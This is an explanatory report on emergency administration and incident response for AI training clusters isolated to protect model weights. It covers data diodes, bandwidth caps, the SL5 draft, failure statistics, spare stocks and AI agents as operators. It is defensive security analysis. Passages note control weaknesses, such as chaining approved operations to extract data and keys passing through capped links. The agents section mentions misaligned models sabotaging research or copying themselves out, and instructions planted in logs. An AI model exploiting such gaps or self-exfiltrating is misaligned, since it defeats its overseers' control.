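# Incident response and emergency administration of AI clusters without two-way remote access

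## What remote access does in an emergency and what an isolated cluster loses

Incident response is the work of noticing, containing and repairing failures and attacks in a computer system. Emergency administration is the hands-on part of that work, such as logging in, stopping programs, restarting services and replacing hardware. On the large clusters of specialised processors (accelerators) that companies use to train AI models, people normally do much of this work remotely. The engineer on call connects from home, the maker of a failed switch connects from its support office, and an outside security firm investigates a suspected break-in over the network. They all rely on two-way remote access, a live connection from outside that lets a person send commands to a system and see its responses.

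Some proposed designs remove two-way remote access to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, called them "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work" in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks protection in five levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), aims to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Every network link is a risk against such an attacker, because a connection that carries an engineer's session into the cluster could also carry an intruder's, and one that brings diagnostic data out could also bring out weights. These designs therefore cut the cluster off from outside networks or let data cross in one direction only. Either approach makes it harder to repair the cluster when the people who know how are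 off site.

### The four steps of a response

A training job runs one program on thousands of accelerators, which exchange results after every step and wait for one another before starting the next. An ordinary fault, such as a dead network card in one server, can therefore stall the whole job. If this happens at two in the morning, the monitoring software pages the on-call engineer, who logs in from home.

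She *observes* on a dashboard that the step counter stopped at 01:52. She *diagnoses* the fault by listing the processes that are waiting, working out which server they are waiting for, querying that server's hardware and finding the dead card in its error log. She *acts* by dropping the server from the job and restarting training from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. She *verifies* the fix by watching the step counter move again and checking that the model's error rate is roughly where it was before the stall. A guide for electric utilities from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar sequence, in which operators can use near-real-time data from their equipment to spot an anomaly, remedy it and investigate the chain of events behind it.

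Observing and verifying require data to leave the cluster, while acting requires data to enter it. Diagnosis requires both, because the engineer chooses each query based on the result of the last. The dashboard showed the engineer only that the job had stopped. She found the card by querying one server out of thousands, and nobody could have known beforehand that she would need that server's error log. If the cluster had only been able to send data out, she could have read the log only if somebody had already set up the cluster to export it.

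Remote troubleshooting also sends much more data out of the cluster than in. An engineer's commands total a few hundred bytes, while server logs can run to gigabytes. For faults that are hard to diagnose, engineers sometimes want a copy of an accelerator's memory, which contains weights during training. The traffic that helps diagnosis most can therefore look much like the theft that the boundary exists to prevent.

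### Five kinds of boundary

The strictest boundary is an air gap, where the protected system has no network connection to outside networks. Other boundaries keep a link but restrict it. A one-way boundary uses a hardware device called a data diode to let data pass in only one direction. The diode is typically an optical link with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no light can travel back, whatever software runs at either end.

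Ordinary network traffic cannot cross a data diode unaided, because a login session begins with messages in both directions and most file transfers depend on acknowledgements from the receiver. Diode products therefore end the session on the sending side, pass only the contents across, and start a new session on the receiving side, according to the manufacturer's page *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* (Owl Cyber Defense). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) lists both functions, one-way flow and protocol termination, in its guidance on connecting networks of different sensitivity. In an emergency, files, log lines and readings can cross a diode, but nobody can log in through one in either direction.

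The direction of a data diode depends on what the operator needs to protect. NCC Group's *Private Sector Cyber Resilience and the Role of Data Diodes* distinguishes two main uses, protecting secrets and protecting assets, and notes that their goals are typically radically different. The operator of a power plant or a building has an asset to protect from hostile commands, so an outbound-only diode is suitable. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of research programmes at the US defence department, describes a project to test a low-cost diode of this kind, which reads data from protected equipment and passes it to a local network or a cloud service. The team that carried out and oversaw the tests included the manufacturer, Fend, and a research laboratory of the US Army Corps of Engineers. *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, a page by another vendor, OPSWAT, argues for keeping the outbound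 flow because a hard disconnection also cuts off the operational data that staff need to run a plant. An outsider behind an outbound diode can observe, verify and diagnose whatever the exported data reveal. They cannot act on the equipment unless the operator also installs a timed bypass, hardware beside the gateway that opens a two-way connection when someone switches it on locally and closes it after a set time.

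An outside responder most needs data to flow out of the cluster, which is the flow that weight protection most needs to block, and this conflict recurs throughout the subject. A fast outbound diode would carry the model weights out as readily as the logs. An *inbound-only* boundary is the natural choice against theft, since patches, data and instructions can enter and nothing can leave, but it is close to useless for an outside responder. The engineer at home could send in a restart command if someone had set up a program inside to accept it, but she would not know that the job had stalled or, afterwards, whether the restart had worked.

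A third arrangement uses *two opposed one-way links*. Each diode passes data in only one direction, but together they form a two-way connection. Security engineers would call each link a return path for the other, meaning a channel that carries data against the other's permitted direction. How much an outsider can do over this connection depends on the filters at each end. If the inbound link accepts only approved files and the outbound link passes only readings in a fixed format, the engineer can still work through all four steps, though slowly and with a limited set of actions. Without filters, both the engineer and an intruder have close to ordinary remote access.

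The remaining option for a connected cluster is a *two-way link with a hardware bandwidth cap*, which limits how much data can leave per second. The cap protects model weights because they are so large. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to copy at 5 kilobits per second. At that rate, a full screen of terminal text (80 columns by 24 lines) takes about three seconds, so an engineer could use a slow login session, but a one-gigabyte bundle of logs would take more than eighteen days. A cap therefore still lets an outsider carry out all four steps, and mainly hampers diagnosis that requires a lot of data. An attacker could also carry out those steps by sending commands through the link, and could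 steal small secrets such as a 256-bit encryption key, which takes about a twentieth of a second to send.

Under a *full air gap*, an outsider can do nothing over a network. People carry data across by hand on drives or discs. NCC Group warns that this adds the risk of human error while staff extract, clean and move the data, though the warning appears on a page promoting its own diode.

| Boundary | Observe | Diagnose | Act | Verify |
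|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound only | Yes | Only from data the cluster already exports | No | Yes |
| Inbound only | No | No | Blind: can send instructions, cannot see the result | No |
| Two opposed one-way links | Yes, if the filters pass the readings | Slowly, within what the filters pass | Only actions the inbound filter accepts | Yes, if the filters pass the readings |
| Two-way link with a hardware bandwidth cap | Yes | From text and small files; large files take too long | Yes | Yes |
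| Full air gap | No | No | No | No |

The table covers only what an outsider can do over the link. People inside the boundary can still do all four steps in every row, and they can also leave and describe what they saw.

Besides blocking remote logins, isolation cuts a cluster off from any outside services it depends on. OPSWAT's summary of official guidance for industrial operators distinguishes physical separation from isolation in the strict sense, which is the ability to disconnect and keep operating. Many systems lack that ability because they rely on servers in a neighboring network to check passwords, translate names into addresses, issue certificates, hold backups or keep the time. If the server that checks passwords is outside the boundary, cutting the link may lock out even the staff standing next to the racks. An isolated cluster needs its own copy of each of these services and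 someone on site who can repair them.

### The SL5 draft and the stalled job

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out rules for this kind of isolation in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, where much of a model's value comes from work done inside the company, so a stalled run is expensive.

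The design has two nested boundaries. The outer one is an air gap around the SL5 Network, where staff develop, train and run the protected models. The draft prohibits external network connections. The inner boundary isolates one or more Weight Enclaves within the network, where training jobs run and systems have direct access to protected weights. All of this equipment is in a Red Zone, the physically hardened area that must contain every system with network access to protected information.

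Under these rules, the engineer at home would not get a page about the two o'clock failure, because an alert needs a connection to the outside and the draft contains no exception for alerts. Somebody has to be on duty inside a Red Zone, either in the data centre or in a secure remote office that belongs to the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues also apply two-person integrity, which requires at least two authorised people to be present together in a protected area. Only staff with the highest of the draft's five vetting levels may enter without an escort. A vendor's technician needs a continuous escort, who logs everything the technician does. In ordinary shared data centres, by contrast, short-term local contractors constantly swap servers as routine maintenance, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

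The two people on duty can observe the fault, but describing it to anyone else is harder. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are not allowed in a Red Zone, and all equipment must be wired. So nobody can photograph an error message, hold a phone up to a noisy fan or keep an expert on the line while typing. To make a call, someone must leave through a vestibule with interlocking doors. If anyone stays inside, at least two authorised people must stay, so a crew of two has to leave together.

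Repairs can be delayed because systems in a Weight Enclave refuse all software by default and run only what the organisation has approved. Code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before anyone deploys it there, and the draft bans "interactive coding environments" from the enclave. An engineer who would normally write a ten-line script to find the faulty server has to write it elsewhere on the SL5 Network, have it tested and signed, and send it in. These rules cause no delay if the right tool is already in the enclave. The ban surely covers a notebook in which a researcher types and runs code, but Thiergart and colleagues do not define the term, so it is unclear whether an administrator could use a command prompt in an emergency.

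Some commands also need dual authorisation, which means two authorised people must approve a command before it runs. Under the draft, each organisation chooses which commands need it, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or their encryption keys. At least one approver of an operation on weights must be a custodian from the top vetting level. Restarting a job from a checkpoint plausibly counts as such an operation, because a checkpoint contains the weights. Under the catalogue entry on which the rule is based, organisations should consider the risk of dual authorisation when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. The text the Task Force added includes no similar provision for emergencies in the cluster.

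### A capped boundary around the weights

Data moves both into and out of the draft's Weight Enclaves, although the draft at one point describes them as "air-gapped subnetworks". The same section allows staff to deploy code into an enclave and allows programs elsewhere on the SL5 Network to send requests to the models inside and receive answers. The enclaves are therefore neither one-way nor fully disconnected, as this report uses those terms. A hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave protects the weights. The limit is so low that copying a model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The SL5 Task Force kept this arrangement in the web edition that it updated in June 2026.

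The draft gives no number for the cap and lists the threshold among its open questions, but its order of magnitude can be estimated. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is eight trillion bits, so making its theft take a year would require a limit of about 250 kilobits per second. That rate is enough for text and readings, but a gigabyte of logs would take close to nine hours, and the enclave's normal output uses the same capacity. Anything larger has to leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues recommend processing data inside the enclave and sending out only the results, which is sensible for diagnostics too if the necessary tools are already inside.

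In the table's terms, a responder elsewhere on the SL5 Network has a capped two-way link, though with tighter limits on what may run at the far end, while a responder outside the network faces a full air gap. To protect the weights, this design requires engineers to be somewhere inside the outer boundary, but not necessarily beside the racks. Vendors and outside security firms are ordinarily outside that boundary.

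### What the draft leaves out

The rules above come from a draft that covers only part of NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. The draft supplements ten of the catalogue's twenty families: access control, configuration management, identification and authentication, physical protection, programme management, personnel security, acquisition, supply chain risk, communications protection and system integrity. It does not supplement the families on incident response, maintenance or contingency planning, and it has no procedure for an outage. It does mention incident handling in a few places. For example, a sentence on detecting theft refers to the catalogue's incident-handling control, and the catalogue text that the draft reproduces on insider threats calls for an incident-handling team.

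The later web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June 2026, had not filled the gap as of the summer. It still has 43 controls in ten families and is still labelled version 0.1. That set is partial compared with RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which adapts 262 controls from the same catalogue even though it addresses much weaker opponents, namely organised criminals and insiders.

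Thiergart and colleagues made this selection to prioritise whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and they state that many other controls are necessary. The complete standard is to build on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's standard for cloud providers that handle classified secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online companion, also starts from that standard, then adds and changes controls. Since Impact Level 6 covers incident response, maintenance and contingency planning, a finished SL5 standard would presumably inherit something on all three.

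That is only partly reassuring, because the inherited controls were designed for cloud services that administrators reach over a network, and they would need reworking for a cluster that no outsider can reach. Some of the preparation for emergencies also takes years. A spare-parts store, a repair bench or a room where an escorted technician can work should be in the building plans if it will be inside a Red Zone, where walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure. The number of vetted people needed to staff two-person shifts around the clock depends on what the company expects them to repair. The draft already lists one problem of this kind as an open question, which is how to provide spares for the encryption devices on links between sites. Each link must pass through at least two of these devices in series, from different suppliers, and they "fail closed", so a fault in any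 one of them cuts the link. Until the question is settled, a single broken device could cut off a data centre from the remote office whose staff are supposed to look after it.

The Task Force names availability as a security objective, alongside confidentiality and integrity, but version 0.1 gives it the least support.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published on 4 August, goes further towards one-way boundaries than the SL5 draft. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference, which means running models that are already trained. The design strictly partitions the system, places data diodes between the partitions, and uses mathematical proofs to show that the protocols connecting them behave as specified. Components have only the features the task requires. RAND holds that organisations could build such a centre today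 with proven technology, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access narrow the design's use. Its summary of the proposal gives no procedure for failure or repair, but each constraint removes something a repair crew would want. Limited connectivity keeps outside experts from helping remotely. Fixed software rules out improvised scripts and probably quick patches. Restricted physical access means fewer people in the building to help with repairs.

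*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer and Young (2026), suggests how the designers may have resolved this. It works through the design of an AI data centre that could hold out against a state attacker. The slides do not name the August report, but Steve Comer is at RAND and the design choices match the report's closely: fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and minimal staff on site. For system availability, Comer and Young chose "delay-tolerant, intermittent", meaning that the centre may go down and its users have to be able to wait. That removes most of the urgency from a repair, and with it most of the reason to want remote access. They also cut every feature they judged unnecessary, which leaves less to break, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited upside. The SL5 draft takes roughly the approach they doubt,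 since it overlays controls on a general catalogue.

Intermittent service fits poorly with RAND's recommendation of these centres for emergency response, where users may be least able to wait. The trade-off also suits inference much better than training. A model in service does not change, so staff can reload a failed server from the same stored copy and lose only the requests it was handling. A training run changes at every step, so a failure destroys any work done since the last checkpoint, and thousands of accelerators may sit idle until someone finds the cause. Researchers also change the code and settings of training runs far more often than an operator needs to change a finished service, so fixed software restricts training much more.

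## Hardware and software outages: automatic recovery and tools placed in advance

Large training runs fail several times a day. On well-automated clusters, software inside the cluster repairs most of these failures without anyone logging in, so removing remote access hardly affects them. The rest need a person, and their number depends largely on what the operator automated and stocked beforehand.

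### How often runs fail and how often they need a person

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common accelerators) and stopped 466 times in 54 days. GPU faults caused 58.7% of the 419 unplanned stops. The paper records only three cases that needed significant manual intervention.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions of a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The average rate was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day for some ten weeks, assuming eight GPUs per server. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Faulty GPU memory was the most common cause at 23%, followed by devices on the servers' internal bus at 18%. Software bugs caused 7%.

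*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on two training jobs that each ran on 9,600 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of 63 servers, which the company managed with its own scheduling software.

| Source | GPUs | Period | Unplanned failures | Per 1,000 GPUs per day | Needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
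| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 0.47 | 3 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | about 10 weeks (inferred) | 678 | 0.29 | up to 37 |
| Wan and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter model | 9,600 | 3 months | 155 | 0.18 | no figure |
| Wan and colleagues, 200-billion-parameter model | 9,600 | 1 month | 94 | 0.33 | no figure |
| Lablup | 504 | 55 days | 17 | 0.61 | 17 of 21 recoveries, counted separately |

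The ByteDance rows include only failures that the company's recovery system resolved, and they exclude 51 restarts for planned code changes, so ByteDance's true rates are probably somewhat higher.

Failures per GPU vary about threefold across these clusters, but the share of failures that needed human intervention varies far more. It was under 1% for Llama 3. In the later Meta job, 37 interruptions (5%) came from numerical faults that often required manual investigation. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, so a new bad server turned up roughly every ten days. On Lablup's cluster, which had simpler automation, people carried out 17 of the 21 recoveries. The median manual recovery took 3.3 hours, but some took up to 53 hours because the failure happened at night or on a weekend.

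*L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 428 failure reports filed on a commercial AI platform between May 2023 and April 2024 and found an even higher share: engineers had to read logs by hand in 89.9% of cases. Users of that platform file a report after trying to fix the problem themselves, so the sample contains mostly hard cases. It is useful for understanding what help involves, but not for estimating how often a run needs it.

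An operator planning an isolated cluster therefore needs something close to Meta's level of automation before cutting the link, and larger clusters need it more. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If 5% of those needed a person, the crew would have to handle four a day, although several might come from the same server.

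### Automatic recovery, step by step

1. *Detect the fault.* ByteDance's monitoring software notices an operating-system fault within 2 seconds, a lost GPU within 10 and a dead network card within 30. Without these checks, the first sign is usually a communication timeout after about ten minutes. The software also raises an alarm if the model's error rate suddenly rises fivefold.
2. *Isolate the server.* Meta's tool works out which processors are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one that is holding everybody up. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures to test it. The tool named the right server in 97.8% of cases, and each analysis took less than five seconds.
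3. *Substitute a spare.* Requesting a new server from the general pool can take up to five minutes, so operators reserve a few that are already running and tested. ByteDance keeps four for a job on 1,024 servers.
4. *Reload the checkpoint.* On Lablup's cluster this took 33 minutes on average, and each failure also destroyed about an hour of work done since the last save. ByteDance avoids the slow read from storage by keeping copies of the checkpoint in the memory of other servers.
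5. *Resume.* The processors have to reconnect with one another, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step then takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

At 100,000 GPUs the whole sequence takes about ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the job would do useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues therefore split the job into replicas of thousands of GPUs each, so that when one fails, the others continue while it recovers. This reduces the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar method at Google, in which training pauses for tens of seconds and then continues without the failed group of chips at about 97% of normal speed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that this run, which used several groups of 8,960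 chips in more than one data centre, did useful work 93% of the time.

These designs suit an isolated cluster particularly well because, if the run can continue without the broken part, the repair can wait until the right person is on site.

None of the five steps needs an outside connection in principle, but they can depend on one without anybody noticing. ByteDance's spares, for example, install a system image and download software libraries before they go on standby, so an isolated cluster needs a local source for both.

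### Faults that defeat automatic recovery

Automatic recovery mostly works by replacing a bad machine with a spare. It fails if the software cannot tell which machine is bad, or if the spare has the same problem.

Silent data corruption is the hardest fault to locate. A defective chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and because processors exchange results after each step, the damage spreads to all of them. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to trace the server that had computed them. Investigations of such faults took between several hours and several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that heavy training loads can bring out defects that pass factory testing. Vendors' diagnostics also miss defects, and NVIDIA's tool found only 70% of cases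 at ByteDance.

Google and Meta have since automated much of this work. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two, and finding the faulty machine could take hours. For Gemini 2.5, software immediately repeated any step with suspicious readings and compared checksums from each device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats involved real corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes a vote that Meta uses for its AMD processors. If a step looks wrong, the GPUs in each server compare results in pairs, and the software quarantines the server whose GPU disagrees with all its neighbours. Meta runs the same check on new servers before they join the cluster and catches more than twice as many cases as it does with the vendor's own tool. An isolated operator would have to build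 or obtain tools like these, since the standard ones miss too much.

Faults in shared systems are a different problem because they can affect many servers at once. At ByteDance, a fault in the software that manages the network switches could hang an entire job. Wan and colleagues also plan for a failed switch that takes out 32 servers, far more than their four spares can replace. Storage faults stop both the reading of data and the reloading of checkpoints, whichever servers the job uses.

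A bug in firmware, the software built into a hardware component, can appear in one machine at first and later in many. At Meta, a firmware bug put solid-state drives into read-only mode, and automation removed the affected servers. This works as long as the bug affects only a few servers at a time. If it affected most of them, the cluster would need new firmware from the manufacturer.

Licences and certificates can fail everywhere on the same day. After technicians replaced hardware in Lablup's cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired servers could not rejoin. Automatic retries of a job that needed 60 servers failed for hours. Lablup solved this by switching to licences that any server can use. An expired security certificate could be worse, because it can lock out every server and every spare at once. An isolated site needs its own certificate server, licences that work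 without contacting the vendor, and someone to track expiry dates.

Automatic retries restarted training in only four of 12 sequences on Lablup's cluster, and one sequence failed 30 times in a row. Lablup suggests waiting longer between attempts and stopping when the error code indicates that someone needs to intervene.

### What the site must already hold

ByteDance's four spares cover the failures expected in a single day with 99% confidence, which is enough because somebody refills the pool. An isolated site needs many more, because its stock has to last until the next delivery. At Meta's rate of hardware interruptions, a cluster of 1,000 servers would have about 1.8 a day. If a quarter of these required a replacement server and deliveries arrived every 30 days, the site would use about 13 servers in an average month and would need 23 in stock to be 99% sure of not running out.

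That calculation assumes that failures are independent, which would not hold for a bad batch of parts. The delivery interval must also include time for inspection. Thiergart and colleagues call for checking hardware components for counterfeits and tampering, and it makes sense to do this before storing a part. Spares must also stay free. Lablup had three, but they were often in use for other work when the main job needed them.

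Staff also need known-good system images, which are complete copies of the operating system, drivers and firmware that they can reinstall. The images include firmware because malicious firmware can survive both a reinstallation of the operating system and a new disk, as Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST published in July. They pay particular attention to baseboard management controllers, small processors that let an administrator restart or repair a server even if its operating system has failed. These controllers are very useful to a short-handed crew inside the boundary, but they can also change boot settings and install firmware, so an intruder who controls one can take over the server.

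Some of the most important supplies are files that engineers normally download from the internet. A package mirror is a local copy of the software libraries that the cluster's programs use. Symbol files translate the memory addresses in a crash report into function names, and they must match the exact version of the program or driver that crashed. Offline documentation is equally important because NVIDIA's drivers identify faults by number, and engineers need to look up the response to each one. Code 145 requires resetting the GPU, while code 94 requires only restarting the program.

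The last item is a set of runbooks, which are written procedures for known faults. Staff should rehearse them with every outside connection unplugged, because that is the easiest way to find steps that require a download. Meta's practice of deliberately injecting failures is a good model, since the testers know where the fault is and can check whether the tools find it.

### Diagnostics from a fixed menu

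The SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding may rule out a command prompt inside a Weight Enclave, but signed diagnostic programs can do much of what an engineer would do at one. Staff test and sign each program beforehand. In an emergency, the operator picks a program from a menu, fills in a few values such as a server name and a time range, and gets a result in a fixed format. She can then use that result to choose the next program, but only from those prepared in advance.

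ByteDance's automated procedure is an example of what such a menu could contain. After a communication error, it tests the GPUs, then the links inside each server, then the links between neighbouring servers. If every test passes, it restarts the job, assuming the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, the procedure returns to the previous version of the training code. This order makes sense because the symptom often does not reveal the cause. Of 62 memory-access errors in ByteDance's large jobs in one month, 41 came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure.

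If the older code fails too, the system searches for a bad machine by replaying a shortened version of the job on parts of the cluster. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system first divides them into six groups of four neighbours, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. It then regroups them by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, so the system identifies it as the bad machine. The method assumes that there is one bad machine and that the fault recurs during the replay. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine straight away resolved 33% of failures, a restart 23% and older code 9%, while only 1% needed the replay.

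A menu also suits a boundary with a low limit on outgoing data, because a tool can analyze records inside and export only the result. Meta's tool for finding stalled processors keeps up to a megabyte of records per GPU, or 32 gigabytes for a job on 32,000 GPUs, and its result is the name of one server. Exporting the records would take almost twelve days at the 250 kilobits per second estimated earlier for an SL5 enclave.

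A signed program can still do harm, because signing shows only that somebody approved it. NVIDIA's diagnostic once removed a limit that ByteDance had set on GPU clock frequency and slowed the training run it was supposed to help. Programs that are safe individually may also be unsafe in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current accelerators have no protection against someone who combines individually approved operations to extract data. If one program can copy a region of memory to a file and another can export files, reviewers have to consider them together.

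The menu's main weakness is in handling faults nobody foresaw. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Five organisations, including the makers of the storage and the GPUs, needed a shared monitoring system to diagnose it. In a separate analysis of slow checkpoint writes, Lablup found long queues but could not tell whether they formed in the servers, the network or the storage system, because nobody had set up the necessary measurement. Adding that measurement in a Weight Enclave would require testing and signing new code first.

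An automatic recovery system can remove suspect servers without first identifying the cause of a failure. When a job at ByteDance hung during an evaluation, the system found six servers behaving differently from the rest and replaced all six. Several days of background testing later showed that two of them had defective cores. This approach takes healthy servers out of service to save time, which is another reason for an isolated site to keep a large stock of spares.

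### Getting an emergency fix into the cluster

If neither the menu nor a spare helps, someone has to write new software. Suppose a rare traffic pattern exposes a bug in a communication library and hangs the job. The library's developer works outside the boundary and cannot see the cluster.

She can work on a replica, a smaller system outside the enclave with the same hardware and software but without the protected weights. Her fix must then enter the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues require data from outside to stay in an isolated staging area until automated screening and human review are complete. The fix then goes through the enclave's usual testing and signing. The times below are invented, but they give a sense of the relative durations.

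| Step | Illustrative time |
|---|---|
| Describe the fault and clear the description for release | 2 hours |
| Reproduce the fault on the replica | 18 hours |
| Write the fix and test it on the replica | 4 hours |
| Carry the fix in, hold it in staging and screen it | 4 hours |
| Test it on spare servers inside | 3 hours |
| Sign it, with two approvers | 1 hour |
| Install it and restart from the checkpoint | 1 hour |
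| Watch the run, ready to roll back | 1 hour |
| Total | 34 hours |

Reproducing the fault takes more than half of the total time. With remote access, the developer could have examined the hung job and perhaps found the bug in three hours. Without it, she loses 15 hours, and release, staging and signing add seven. An operator who wants faster fixes should therefore spend money on the replica, and on tools that produce a useful description of the fault, before trying to shorten the security checks.

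Eighteen hours is not a pessimistic estimate, since ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find faulty GPUs in its own building. A small replica may also fail to reproduce the fault, as Lablup's storage bottleneck suggests. If it does, the developer has to ask for more information, and each request adds another round of release and testing. The best place to reproduce the fault may be the stalled cluster itself, which is the right size and already idle. Staff inside can run the developer's test program there, but that program also needs approval.

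Rolling back is often better than using the path at all. Reverting to older code resolved 12 failures in one of ByteDance's two large jobs and 14 in the other, and developers examined the faulty version while training continued. Restarting with changed code took about a minute even on 1,024 servers, because the system left everything else in place. Rollback only works if the older version is still inside the cluster and can read the newest checkpoint. Some firmware also blocks the installation of earlier versions.

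Security patches are an awkward case because the older version has the vulnerability. *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent patches and firmware updates among the regular causes of interruption on large clusters. An air gap makes many vulnerabilities harder to reach, which may leave time for proper testing. ByteDance holds less urgent changes until the next failure stops the job, or applies them after 24 hours by default. An isolated operator could do the same with fixes already signed and stored inside the air gap.

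### AI agents as operators

An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run tools and act on the results, could do part of the diagnosis from inside the boundary. It could start with the logs, since a large training job can produce terabytes of them a day. Even without an agent, log-analysis software built by Jiang and colleagues ranked the faulty server among its top five candidates in 80% of cases.

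The published work on agents is promising but only partly relevant. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) describes a language model that reads the logs of failed software builds for the SAP HANA database and suggests causes and solutions. On-call engineers decide what to do. *AlphaLab* (2026) goes further and uses an AI supervisor to oversee experiments run by other AI agents. When more than 45% of the early experiments in one series failed, the supervisor found that the agents were writing code that did not fit the test program. It added a correction to their shared instructions, and the error rate fell below 10% within three experiments. Agents managing a small web service in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024) completed only a quarter of their tasks on the first attempt and 38% within three attempts, though current models are much more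 capable.

None of these systems repaired a large training cluster. A wrong command on a cluster can idle thousands of GPUs or overwrite a checkpoint, while a mistake with a failed experiment only means running one more. Agents seem ready to read logs and propose the next test, but the evidence for letting them carry out repairs alone is much weaker.

An isolated operator would also have to run the agent's model inside the boundary, on hardware that keeps working when the training cluster fails. The SAP system used a commercial OpenAI model, which a cluster without an outside connection could not call.

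Giving the agent an administrator's privileges creates a new risk, because it could then read checkpoints, change firmware or switch off monitoring. Guo and Tomlinson class autonomous agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned or compromised model as an insider threat that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but version 0.1 of their draft contains no measures specific to it. Even without bad intentions, an agent could do damage if someone planted instructions in the text it reads. A log line may contain training data from the internet, and Guo and Tomlinson note that language models are particularly vulnerable to hostile instructions in untrusted input.

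Code signing covers only part of this. The supervisor in *AlphaLab* changed what the other agents did by editing a text file, which a rule about signed programs might not catch. Instructions for an agent with access to the cluster need the same approval as code.

A cautious arrangement would let the agent read logs and run diagnostics that change nothing, while a person approves any action that affects the weights, the firmware or the training run. This follows Guo and Tomlinson's recommendation that a human give final approval for critical actions. Ordinary recovery software can keep replacing failed servers without the agent or the approver. The approver must understand each proposed action well enough to know when to refuse it, and must be available inside the boundary at any hour.

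## On-site staff: numbers, skills and authority

An isolated cluster needs several people on site at all times, including the person who approves an AI agent's proposed repairs. Because engineers cannot cover these posts on call from home, as they could with remote access, each post needs a vetted person who is awake and on site.

### The arithmetic of continuous cover

Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. An employee on a 40-hour week nominally works 2,080 hours, but five weeks of leave, ten public holidays and 50 hours of training reduce that to 1,750. One post therefore needs about five people, with no slack, because five people supply 8,750 hours, ten fewer than required.

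Suppose a training cluster needs four specialists on every shift: one for servers and accelerators, one for the network and storage, one for the training software and one for security. At five people per role to cover all the shifts, the cluster needs twenty specialists.

A total of twenty staff can satisfy two-person integrity, because Thiergart and colleagues require only that two authorised people be present, not that they share a specialism. A network engineer and a hardware engineer in the same Red Zone satisfy the rule, so a shift of four exceeds the minimum, provided all four may enter without an escort and they work in the same zone. If the data hall and the network room are separate Red Zones, four people can staff both, but a third room has to stay empty until a pair is free.

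Pairing different specialists gives less protection against sabotage than filling each post with two people of the same specialty. A hardware engineer who cannot read a router's configuration cannot tell whether a colleague who is changing it is doing damage. Cross-training would help, but it would also weaken security by giving each person wider knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, instead recommends progressively stricter compartments so that fewer people have complete knowledge.

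Whether a crew of twenty is worth its cost depends on the size of the cluster. If each person costs the company $500,000 a year and a GPU-hour is worth $2 (both figures are assumptions), the crew costs $10 million a year, and a stalled cluster of 100,000 GPUs loses $200,000 an hour. The crew pays for itself if it prevents 50 hours of complete stall a year. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs it would have to prevent 500 hours, or about three weeks, so the crew is much harder to justify.

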